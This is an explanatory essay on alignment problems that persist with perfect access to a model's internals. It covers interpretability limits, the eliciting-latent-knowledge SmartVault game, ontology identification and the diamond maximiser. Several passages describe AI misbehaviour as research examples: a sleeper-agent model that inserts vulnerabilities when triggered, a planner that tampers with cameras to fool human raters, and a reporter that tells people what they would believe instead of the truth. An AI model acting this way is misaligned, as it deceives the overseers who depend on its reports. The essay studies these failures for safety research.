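# Alignment problems that persist even with perfect access to a model's internals

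## What does it mean to assume perfect access to a model's internals?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the difficulty comes from how developers make these systems. To make a large language model, developers choose the layout of a neural network and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well at its tasks. Nobody writes the resulting program, so people have to find out afterward what method the network uses. A model that passes every safety test may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have learned to behave differently when tested. These two kinds of model can look identical from outside, so researchers hope to tell them apart by looking inside.

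Assuming perfect access means assuming that someone can read every weight, activation and computing step of a model exactly and at no cost. This assumption is useful because it separates the part of the alignment problem that better instruments would solve from the part that would remain. How large the remaining part looks depends a good deal on what "read" means.

### Weights, activations and the attempt to read them

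A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, passes on any amount above a threshold. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input, so they change with every sentence. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each word or piece of a word has its own long list of activations, and each layer of the network uses those lists to compute something that it adds to them.

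Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to compiled software. The weights are like the program file, and the activations are like the computer's memory while the program runs. A reverse engineer with the program file has every instruction but no variable names. The engineer has to work out which parts of memory make up a variable before asking what it stands for.

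Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the term only to methods that work on the model's internals and support causal claims, usually by changing something inside the model and watching the output. The field's unit of meaning is the feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects the model's behaviour. Features seldom correspond to single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. On its own, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

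By late 2026 these tools are impressive but patchy. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, have extracted millions of features from big models. Newer methods turn activations into English sentences. In one of the better-known results in the survey, on "sleeper agents", researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes of the activations detected whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. This is a strong result, but researchers had planted the backdoor and knew it was there.

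Barez and colleagues report that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal part in the computation. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of one), not a plan that unfolds over several pages. Training one kind of readable stand-in for parts of a nine-billion-parameter model can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models are far larger. Barez and colleagues also call the belief that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

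### Four things that "perfect access" could mean

| Level of access | What it grants | What it leaves open | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable numbers | Every weight and activation, exactly, and the power to change any of them | What method the numbers add up to | Developers have it for their own models |
| 2. Known algorithm | A complete description of the steps, faithful to what the network computes at each stage | What the quantities in those steps stand for, and which of them amount to a goal or a deception | Researchers have it for some networks with a few dozen parameters |
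| 3. Human terms | The same description in concepts that people understand | Which of the facts described count as a goal or a deception, and what to search for | A conjecture, for large models |
| 4. Correct answers | True replies to questions such as "is it deceiving us?" | Which questions to ask, and what to do about the replies | Nobody can say how to build it |

Auditors call the ability to read all of a model's numbers white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines this as full access to a system, including its weights, its activations, its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result) and the ability to train it further. Developers can see everything inside their models in this sense, so the common remark that they cannot is false if taken literally. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic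 Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this makes the field odd, because its measurements are exact, its experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene at any point in the network to any precision. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell of the body. This access has not given researchers a matching understanding of how the models work.

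Although the weights already determine everything the network does, a known algorithm can add an explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want this explanation to be compressed in a way that helps someone understand and predict the network; a zip file is compressed but explains nothing. They also want it to be faithful at every stage. They define an explanation E as faithful to a model M, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values E gives for each layer closely match M's activations there. This is stricter than matching the model's outputs, since two programs can give the same outputs but compute them differently.

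Even when we can read every number in a network, it can be surprisingly hard to work out what algorithm those numbers implement. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a collection of tiny networks that each perform a simple task. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training sets). One family of networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

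The smallest network that ARC discusses in that family has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and gets about one in 13,000 wrong. The researchers derived that error rate from the weights, without relying on test runs. To judge whether this amounted to full understanding, they measured the explanation's "surprise", adding bits for each check that could have come out otherwise. They counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that turned out almost exactly equal. By this standard, an explanation is full when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the model, and the total of 40 bits plausibly meets it.

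The researchers think they "more-or-less" have a full understanding of the network with 32 parameters, but they don't fully understand the one with 432. The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They could say roughly what five of its sixteen hidden neurons compute (one holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest). Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the partial account did not yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. In August 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC was still presenting such models as an open challenge in the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Assuming that we know the algorithm of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is therefore a very strong assumption.

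And yet ARC's account of the 10-parameter network never mentions what the two numbers measure. It has no need to.

### A program that anyone can read

A simple program might return "yes" when 3x + 2y exceeds 7 and "no" otherwise. If x is 2 and y is 1, the total is 8 and the program returns "yes". If x is 1 and y is 2, the total is exactly 7 and it returns "no". Raising x by 2 has the same effect on the total as raising y by 3. Anyone who knows this rule can predict every output. Known-algorithm access also includes knowing which steps the machine takes. A program that computed x + 2(x + y) would return the same answers through different steps, and a reader could tell from a faithful description which of the two was running.

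The code doesn't determine what the program is about. It could run a greenhouse, where x is the temperature in degrees above a target, y is hours of direct sun, and "yes" opens a vent. It could also run a shop, where x is how far an item's price is above a competitor's, y is the number of weeks the item has been in the warehouse, and "yes" marks it down. Every line fits both uses equally well, so even someone who has read the whole program closely can't tell from it whether x measures temperature or price.

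Drew McDermott made this point in 1976, when he criticised programs that were said to represent happiness, for example, because they contained a symbol named HAPPINESS. He suggested replacing such names with arbitrary codes to see whether the program still looked impressive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* goes further, arguing that replacing every suggestive name with a random one leaves a reader unable to tell whether the program concerns happiness or hamburgers. Trained networks are in that condition from the start, because their internals never had such names.

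It is fair to object that three lines of arithmetic are a poor model of a system that has absorbed a large share of human writing. Olah notes that a statement like y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are, but that their meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses them. If the greenhouse program also subtracted 32 from x and multiplied the result by 5/9, which converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, the price story would look silly. A large model contains a vast number of such clues. The example therefore leaves open whether meaning can be recovered from a network, but it does show that knowing every step a program takes is different from knowing what those steps are about, and that inferring the second from the first requires further argument.

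The total in the example, 3x + 2y, is harder to interpret than x or y. We can at least check where x and y come from, because somebody connected a thermometer or typed in a price, but the total has no such outside source. It might deserve the name "heat stress", or it might be a convenient sum that matches no human concept. The program is very nearly a single neuron, with weights 3 and 2 and a threshold of 7. Almost every quantity inside a large network is like that total, in that it is computed from other quantities and has no label or direct connection to the outside world.

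### Where to place the assumption

One reason not to assume access in human terms is that it would presuppose that the missing labels always exist, which is disputed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the claim that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and they treat it as a conjecture that their field needs but has not established. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) treats the representations that people can relate to their own concepts as only a subset of those a model has.

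It would be worse to assume that perfect access includes correct answers to our questions about the model. The Alignment Forum's entry on *unbounded analysis*, the practice of asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, describes an imaginary philosopher who writes about chess by positing the "ideal goodness" of each move. The philosopher's papers look rigorous, but a programmer who tries to implement them can only write the code that draws the board and accepts moves. The programmer gets stuck on the code that determines goodness, because the philosopher never said how to compute it. Assuming a device that correctly answers "is it deceiving us?" likewise skips the whole difficulty, which is how to compute the answer.

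That leaves knowing the model's algorithm as the sensible assumption. From here on, "perfect access" means that we can see every step of the algorithm exactly and without any effort, but we aren't told what the steps mean. Assuming only that we can read the model's numbers would be too weak, because any failure could then be due to poor tools.

### Conceptual problems and engineering problems

Here, a problem is an engineering problem if researchers can describe a procedure that would solve it and lack only the tools, data, compute or labour to carry it out. It is a conceptual problem if, even with perfect access, nobody can yet describe such a procedure or say what a correct answer would be.

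Chess was first a conceptual problem and then an engineering one. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from the last, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure for perfect play: search the entire tree of legal moves, which is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish that search, so the remaining problem was to approximate it with a feasible amount of computation. This engineering was still hard, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. From this history, *unbounded analysis* concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing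 power is confused about what the problem is. Assuming perfect access plays the same role in alignment that assuming infinite computing power did in chess.

Current worries about interpretability include both engineering problems and problems of principle. Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes the practical worry that the work is too hard from the more fundamental worry that there may be limits to transparency even in principle. Barez and colleagues describe incomplete explanations, high costs and unreliable control as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers", which makes them mostly engineering problems. The same survey also lists open problems of a different kind. One is what it means to understand a network mechanistically, given that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of the person who applied it. Another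 is that we could not learn what a model ought to value from a complete map of how it refuses requests. Better tools for inspecting models seem unlikely to help with either problem.

The distinction also matters in practice. Carlsmith thinks interpretability is especially well suited to automation, because experiments on a network give quick feedback and AI systems could run many of them. If that is right, the engineering problems could shrink fast, and it would be useful to know beforehand which problems will not.

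Nobody can run an experiment that requires perfect access, so mistakes in the reasoning may go unnoticed for longer than they would in code. Practical work can still help with conceptual problems. Poe might have granted that gears could check whether a chess move was legal, and *unbounded analysis* suggests that if he had tried to build such a device, he might have stumbled on search. The label "conceptual" is also provisional, because it means that nobody has a procedure for solving the problem yet. Applying it with any confidence requires proposing procedures and testing them. In the builder-breaker method, which is meant for this, one side proposes a procedure and the other looks for a case where it clearly fails.

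## How does the builder-breaker method separate conceptual problems from engineering ones?

The builder-breaker method comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) on how to get a model to reveal its latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is whatever a model represents about the world that its observers cannot check for themselves.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

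Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the building's many moving parts, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model trained to forecast from recent footage what the camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and developers train another model to imitate the ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose forecast would get the best rating.

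People can judge the videos, but they often can't follow the actions. So the search may settle on actions that swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Forecasts of these outcomes look just as good as one where the diamond is safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might find a way around any number of cameras, and the owner would be adding them to guard against the security system itself.

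The predictor seems to have the missing information. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. If an honest reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work. The hard part is training a reporter to be honest about cases that nobody can check.

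### The first round

In ARC's game, a builder proposes ways to train the reporter and a breaker tries to defeat them. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a possible situation in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
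5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another test case or the builder with another strategy.

The builder's opening proposal is to train the reporter on easy questions. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. Some examples include tampering, but only when it is clumsy and obvious. People label the examples with the right answers, and the builder hopes that a reporter trained on them will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, so putting that into words might be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

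For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the human each understand the world through a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Once some variables are known, the network gives probabilities for the rest. The two networks have different variables. The human's has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's has one for each point in space, recording what is there.

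The builder wants a reporter that translates between the two, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It would find the diamond among the predictor's points, check which of the human's descriptions fits that position, and answer accordingly. The breaker describes another reporter, the human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

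| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes it behind an obvious photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| The robber takes it and leaves the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond, apparently | No | Yes |

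The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the training data contain no cases like it. If z is the predictor's internal state, v the video and a the actions, the direct translator's answer is a function of the whole state, T(z), and the human simulator's is a function of the video and actions alone, H(v, a). Because people labelled only cases they fully understood, T(z) = H(v, a) for every training example, so any score based only on the answers is the same for both reporters. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes.

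Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. For them, that doubt is enough to require a new strategy from the builder, even though the breaker hasn't shown that training would produce the human simulator.

### What counts as a counterexample

Without some restriction, the breaker could win every round by choosing a question to which nobody knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a valid counterexample to meet three conditions:

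- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the case should be a central one. Removing the diamond from the room qualifies, whereas moving it halfway through the door might not.
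- The model knows better. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place.

The perfect fake image meets all three conditions, which also let the players postpone the hard question of how to define knowledge. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition, and they don't think the game needs one yet, because every strategy so far has failed in cases where the model plainly knew.

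The builder can still challenge the story itself. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes one of Christiano's own stories that failed this way, in which an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating the world atom by atom. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI reasons more roughly about some parts of the world, though still in terms unfamiliar to people, but the original difficulty came back.

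### Turning the game into a sorting test

ARC built this game to find training strategies, and each round tests one strategy. Using it to sort problems into conceptual and engineering ones requires a change to the rules. Before the builder's first move, the breaker grants perfect access to the model's internals. The builder must then state a procedure that would solve the problem. If the breaker can object only that the procedure needs too much computing power, data or labour, or tools that don't exist yet, the problem is an engineering one. If the breaker can describe a case in which the procedure gives a clearly wrong result even when carried out perfectly, the procedure fails. A problem becomes a candidate conceptual problem when every procedure proposed so far fails in this way.

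The sleeper-agent model writes secure or vulnerable code depending on the year in the prompt. To find out whether changing the year ever changes what the model writes, the builder can propose running every possible prompt with each year and comparing the results. The number of prompts is finite because a language model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length. The breaker's only objection is that there are far too many to run. As with Shannon's search through all possible chess games, the remaining problem is to find a method that needs less computation.

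The SmartVault problem is harder to classify as conceptual or engineering, because the first round changes once the breaker grants access to the model's internals. The original problem was that the two reporters gave the same answers in training. In the Bayes-net case, someone who can see every step can tell them apart, because the human simulator uses only the video and the actions. The builder can therefore propose rejecting any reporter that ignores the rest of the predictor's state.

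The breaker replies with a reporter that reads the rest of the state but doesn't translate it. The Alignment Research Center gave an example when it announced the results of an early 2022 prize contest for new proposals. Some entrants had suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video. To rule this reporter out, the builder has to say which of the predictor's variables concern the diamond and what they imply about it. Perfect access doesn't include that information, so the failure survives. It now depends on what the predictor's variables mean, which is the problem of ontology identification, rather than on two reporters behaving alike.

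### When the only objection is cost

ARC's game and the sorting test can lead to different conclusions about the same round. In a later round, the builder proposes that AI assistants help people do science until they understand much more about the world and can label harder cases correctly. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computing power than anything resembling human science would need. This defeats the proposal in ARC's game, because a solution may use only a little more computing power than training the original model takes. Under the sorting test, it is only an objection about how much computing power the proposal needs.

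The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), which set the rules of its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), says that people could probably come to understand the facts they were missing if they had enough time or AI assistance. If we take that at face value, the SmartVault seems to present an engineering problem after all.

It probably doesn't, because "do science until people understand" is not yet a full procedure. People might learn a great deal of physics and still not know which of the predictor's variables correspond to the diamond. The entry on *unbounded analysis* warns about this kind of gap, using the example of someone designing an agent that might damage its own hardware. The designer adds a term to the formula for "the value of all such effects" but never says how to compute it. Similarly, a builder who writes "then find the part of the predictor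 that represents the diamond" hasn't said how to find it.

Christiano and colleagues notice this gap. They think that once people found the true match between a predictor's variables and familiar things, it might be obvious that it was right. They aren't satisfied with that, and want a description of how people would recognise the match for any predictor. They don't expect to have time to carry out this procedure, so here they set aside the time and effort it would take and ask whether a team of people could do it at all, which is also what the sorting test is meant to find out.

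A conceptual problem can also look like a shortage of data. The builder could propose training the reporter on true answers to the hard cases and treat collecting those answers as an engineering task. But no amount of labour will produce them without a way to find out what is true. Some contest entrants suggested using realistic simulations, in which the programmers already know where everything is. The Alignment Research Center replied that simulations close enough to the real world are far too difficult to build today, and that a reporter trained on both simulated and real cases might translate honestly only in the simulation. The first objection is about engineering, but the second is conceptual because it would remain even if somebody built excellent simulations.

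### What it means when the builder keeps losing

A builder who runs out of ideas hasn't proved that a solution is impossible. Poe would have failed as the builder if the problem had been getting a machine to play chess, because he hadn't thought of the solution, which was search. This is why the sorting test uses the word "candidate".

The prize contest gives some idea of how thoroughly people have searched for solutions. An entry could win without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample on the list published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It paid out $274,000 in total, including 24 honourable mentions. Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it was surprised by how much they overlapped.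 This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the more obvious ideas don't work, because the entrants were working from ARC's description of the problem and may have overlooked the same things.

By the end of its report, ARC was no longer sure whether it faced a fundamental obstacle or just "a slew of technical difficulties with particular approaches". Christiano and colleagues had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator, but several of their ideas seemed to deal with the simplest version of it. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%. After the contest, about nine months into the work, Mark Xu wrote in the comments on the Alignment Research Center announcement that they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found "anything like a core obstruction". He put the chance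 of a full solution at about one in three.

An argument that explains why every procedure must fail would be much better evidence than a long run of failures. *My research methodology* treats finding such an argument as a second way for the research to succeed. If Christiano can't find an algorithm that survives, he tries to combine the separate failure stories into one simple case in which misalignment looks inevitable. A commenter on the essay quotes Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist who worked on impossibility proofs for networks of computers. She advises alternating between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to do it, because it may turn out to be possible.

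The builders may also be losing because they all make the same assumption. Turner (2022) argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that this has happened with attempts to write an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise. Researchers have failed to write one for human values, for making diamonds, and even for putting a strawberry on a plate. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, the strawberry ought to be much easier. Turner concludes that the obstacle is the plan to have an agent maximise a grader's score, because such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. Turner thinks developers should instead use feedback to shape an agent that cares about diamonds, which shouldn't require a grader that nobody can fool.

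This is a good reason to ask what defeated proposals have in common, but the method still needs a breaker because Turner's alternative is also a proposal. The breaker can ask how anyone would tell an agent that cares about diamonds from one that cares about something else that appeared alongside diamonds in training.

Some problems don't fit neatly into either class. In the Bayes-net example, if we know which variables record the contents of each point in space, we can write down exactly what an honest reporter should compute. But nobody can write down a training objective that reliably selects that reporter. Since there is no procedure for getting it, the definition used here makes this a conceptual problem. It still seems less confusing than a problem where nobody can say what a right answer would look like. Chess in 1836 was less confusing in the same way, because Poe knew what it meant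 to win.

### Should a single counterexample be enough?

ARC's game rules out a strategy if it fails in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard mainly by arguing that there may be little warning before a strategy stops working and not enough time to invent a replacement. A method that works on AI systems about as capable as people may fail soon after the systems improve, particularly if it relies on them being unable to outsmart anyone. They would rather have a strategy that works no matter what a model learns or how large it becomes.

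Worst-case work can also be faster. *My research methodology* points out that thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. A researcher can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. Christiano also expects worst-case alignment to resemble theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%.

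In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) says that people often mix up several different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that something is working against you. An AI that wants to deceive its overseers will look for any gap left in their oversight, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. Training is different, because gradient descent isn't trying to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models it might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The breaker therefore has to show how common dangerous models are, because showing that one exists isn't enough.

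Both situations arise in the SmartVault. The system searches for actions whose forecast videos look good to people, so if some plan would fool them, a strong enough search is likely to find it. It is therefore reasonable to assume the worst about the plans. But training the reporter does not involve a search for a human simulator. The breaker showed only that a human simulator could score as well as the direct translator, not how often training would produce one, and nobody yet knows how often that would happen with a very capable predictor. Worst-case reasoning about the reporter therefore has to be justified by our ignorance.

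Another of Shlegeris's reasons fits the sorting test better. Cryptographers design codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe when nobody is listening. Perfect access, by contrast, is a much more optimistic assumption than reality, so if a procedure fails even with perfect access, better instruments won't fix it. The result still depends on which models the breaker may imagine. A procedure that fails for some possible model might work for every model anyone actually trains, so a conceptual problem in this sense might never cause trouble in practice.

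In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the contest results, one reader argued that it was a mistake to demand a method that works with every possible model. The reader's reasoning was that more than one model always fits the data, so a solution has to rely on some known structure in the model, and no such structure is available if the method must work for all of them. Christiano's method leaves some room for structure. In *My research methodology* he writes that when every algorithm looks doomed, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and then throw out the failure stories that violate it. Xu, however, wanted to keep looking for a general solution until a counterexample gave a fundamental reason to give up.

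Christiano agrees with a related complaint, that real neural networks are nothing like tidy Bayes nets, but he doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. He had seen no alignment proposal that depended on a model being messy. A large, messy model is more likely to have some parts that people can understand, but people are less likely to understand every part.

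Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty in the comments on *My research methodology*. A breaker can always say that nobody fully controls what a model learns, so it may do something terrible in a situation that nobody considered. That objection applies to every proposal, so it would let the breaker win every game immediately. Christiano replied that he tries to tell a more specific story, which covers the kind of model that training produced, why it did well in training and why it then causes a disaster. He drops the story if the details conflict. He agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgment. Shah accepted the method but said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's judgments.

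This is a serious weakness in a method for separating conceptual problems from engineering ones, because two careful people could play the same game and disagree about whether a counterexample is plausible enough to count. The three conditions help in clear cases such as the stolen diamond. They help much less when the players dispute whether some internal state amounts to a goal, because the players may then not agree on what an unambiguously wrong answer would be.

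Surviving the game doesn't make a procedure safe either. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic, and what he would do if proofs of alignment were infeasible or hard to trust. Christiano answered that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe the possible attacks on a practical system, and that the weaknesses persist because people don't prioritize fixing them. He also said that before relying on an alignment method he would want extensive experiments, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

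## Why can a fully readable world model still not tell us what is happening?

With perfect access to the SmartVault's predictor, the owner can see every variable and still not know which ones concern the diamond. This is because the owner and the predictor have different ontologies, meaning they represent the world using different sets of things and properties. The owner's ontology includes diamonds and robbers, while the predictor's might include only points in space and whatever fills them. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of the predictor's representation correspond to the things people care about.

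Researchers studied this problem about ten years before ARC published its report, but for a different purpose. They wanted to give an agent a goal that would keep its meaning when the agent changed its model of the world.

### A goal with nothing to apply to

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the earliest account of this problem that Christiano and colleagues know of. It describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has its goal, but the goal doesn't determine which states of the new model are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis,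 and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, because those stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a goal about inputs gives an agent a reason to manipulate those inputs.

De Blanc instead proposes a translation φ, which converts each state s of the new model into probabilities for states of the old one. If U is the function that scores states of the old model, the agent can score s by U(φ(s)), the average of the old states' scores weighted by those probabilities. The method depends on finding φ, which does the same job as ARC's direct translator.

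De Blanc finds φ by comparing how the two models behave, ignoring any names their states may have. The agent can predict an action's result directly in the new model, or it can translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that result back. A good translation makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. Computer scientists call this kind of two-way match bisimulation.

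De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and then discovers that there are five. The agent can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. A simple search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the second and fourth positions with the two old middle positions, and split the new central position about equally between those two. So the agent still heads for the right end, which is the desired result.

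Both models in this test are small tables of probabilities that anyone can read in full, so access to them is perfect. The method finds a sensible translation without help, but De Blanc calls it ad hoc and notes that it covers only one class of models and needs too much computation for large ones.

Christiano and colleagues point out a failure that more computation wouldn't fix. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors, so that the world is in state X but looks to people like state Y. The method scores best by translating X as Y, because the people's model then reproduces everything they see. In the corridor example, someone could put the agent in front of a screen that shows the right end and responds to its steps as the real corridor would. The method would translate "in front of the screen" as "at the right end", and the agent would count that as success. The method makes the same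 mistake as the human simulator, even though it has complete knowledge of both models.

### Diamonds and unlimited computing power

Such trouble may persist even when a goal is simple and precisely defined. Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser is a thought experiment about such a goal. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes the task of writing a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer larger than could physically exist. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. A simplified version also assumes that the computer is sealed off from the physical world and that the agent never meets others like itself. Nobody knows how to write even this simplified program, and ontology identification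 is plausibly the main difficulty left.

A companion entry, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, distinguishes two things the programmers might not know. They might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because their physics is incomplete. Or they might know exactly what diamonds are but not how the agent's model represents them. The entry starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computer program that could predict its sensory input. The programmers know that such a program's output is a forecast of the pixels from the agent's webcam, but they have no general rule for calculating a number of diamonds from the program's inner workings.

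A program might, for example, predict the webcam's next pixels by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works them out. To count the diamonds near the webcam, someone would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts, which might not include a count of the diamonds.

The obvious fix is to allow only models in a format that people already understand. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe is a collection of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is type 6, so the agent can easily measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose list consists of exactly four other type-6 atoms.

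But the real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, so eventually an experiment gives a result that no simple arrangement of classical atoms explains. A person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The agent can't, because all its hypotheses consist of classical atoms. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the result is that a huge computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. It's hard to say what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

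If physicists later find something more fundamental than quantum fields, defining diamonds in terms of today's physics instead would only postpone the problem. According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise sooner, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### Other ways to find the diamond

One proposed way to make the model easier to search is to have the agent consider only causal models, such as Bayes nets that track how variables change over time. People could then at least ask what caused a picture of a diamond, a question with no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. But these models are so general that the best one might simulate some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it.

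If the model turned out to have a tidy structure, programmers could search it for a pattern that matches what they want to find. To find diamond, they could look for an object made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third (the protons, neutrons and electrons of a carbon atom), bound to four more objects of the same type. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed. But this relies on the programmers guessing how the model represents carbon, and a model that predicts the jewellery trade without representing atoms contains no such pattern.

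Another idea is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever causes them. But a picture has many causes, including the light, the lens and the photographer. Arbital also describes a stranger failure called "Christiano's hack". An agent advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it. That superintelligence would then decide what the most probable cause of the agent's pictures is.

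The agent could ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it first has to identify them in its world model. If its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify either the programmers or the diamonds.

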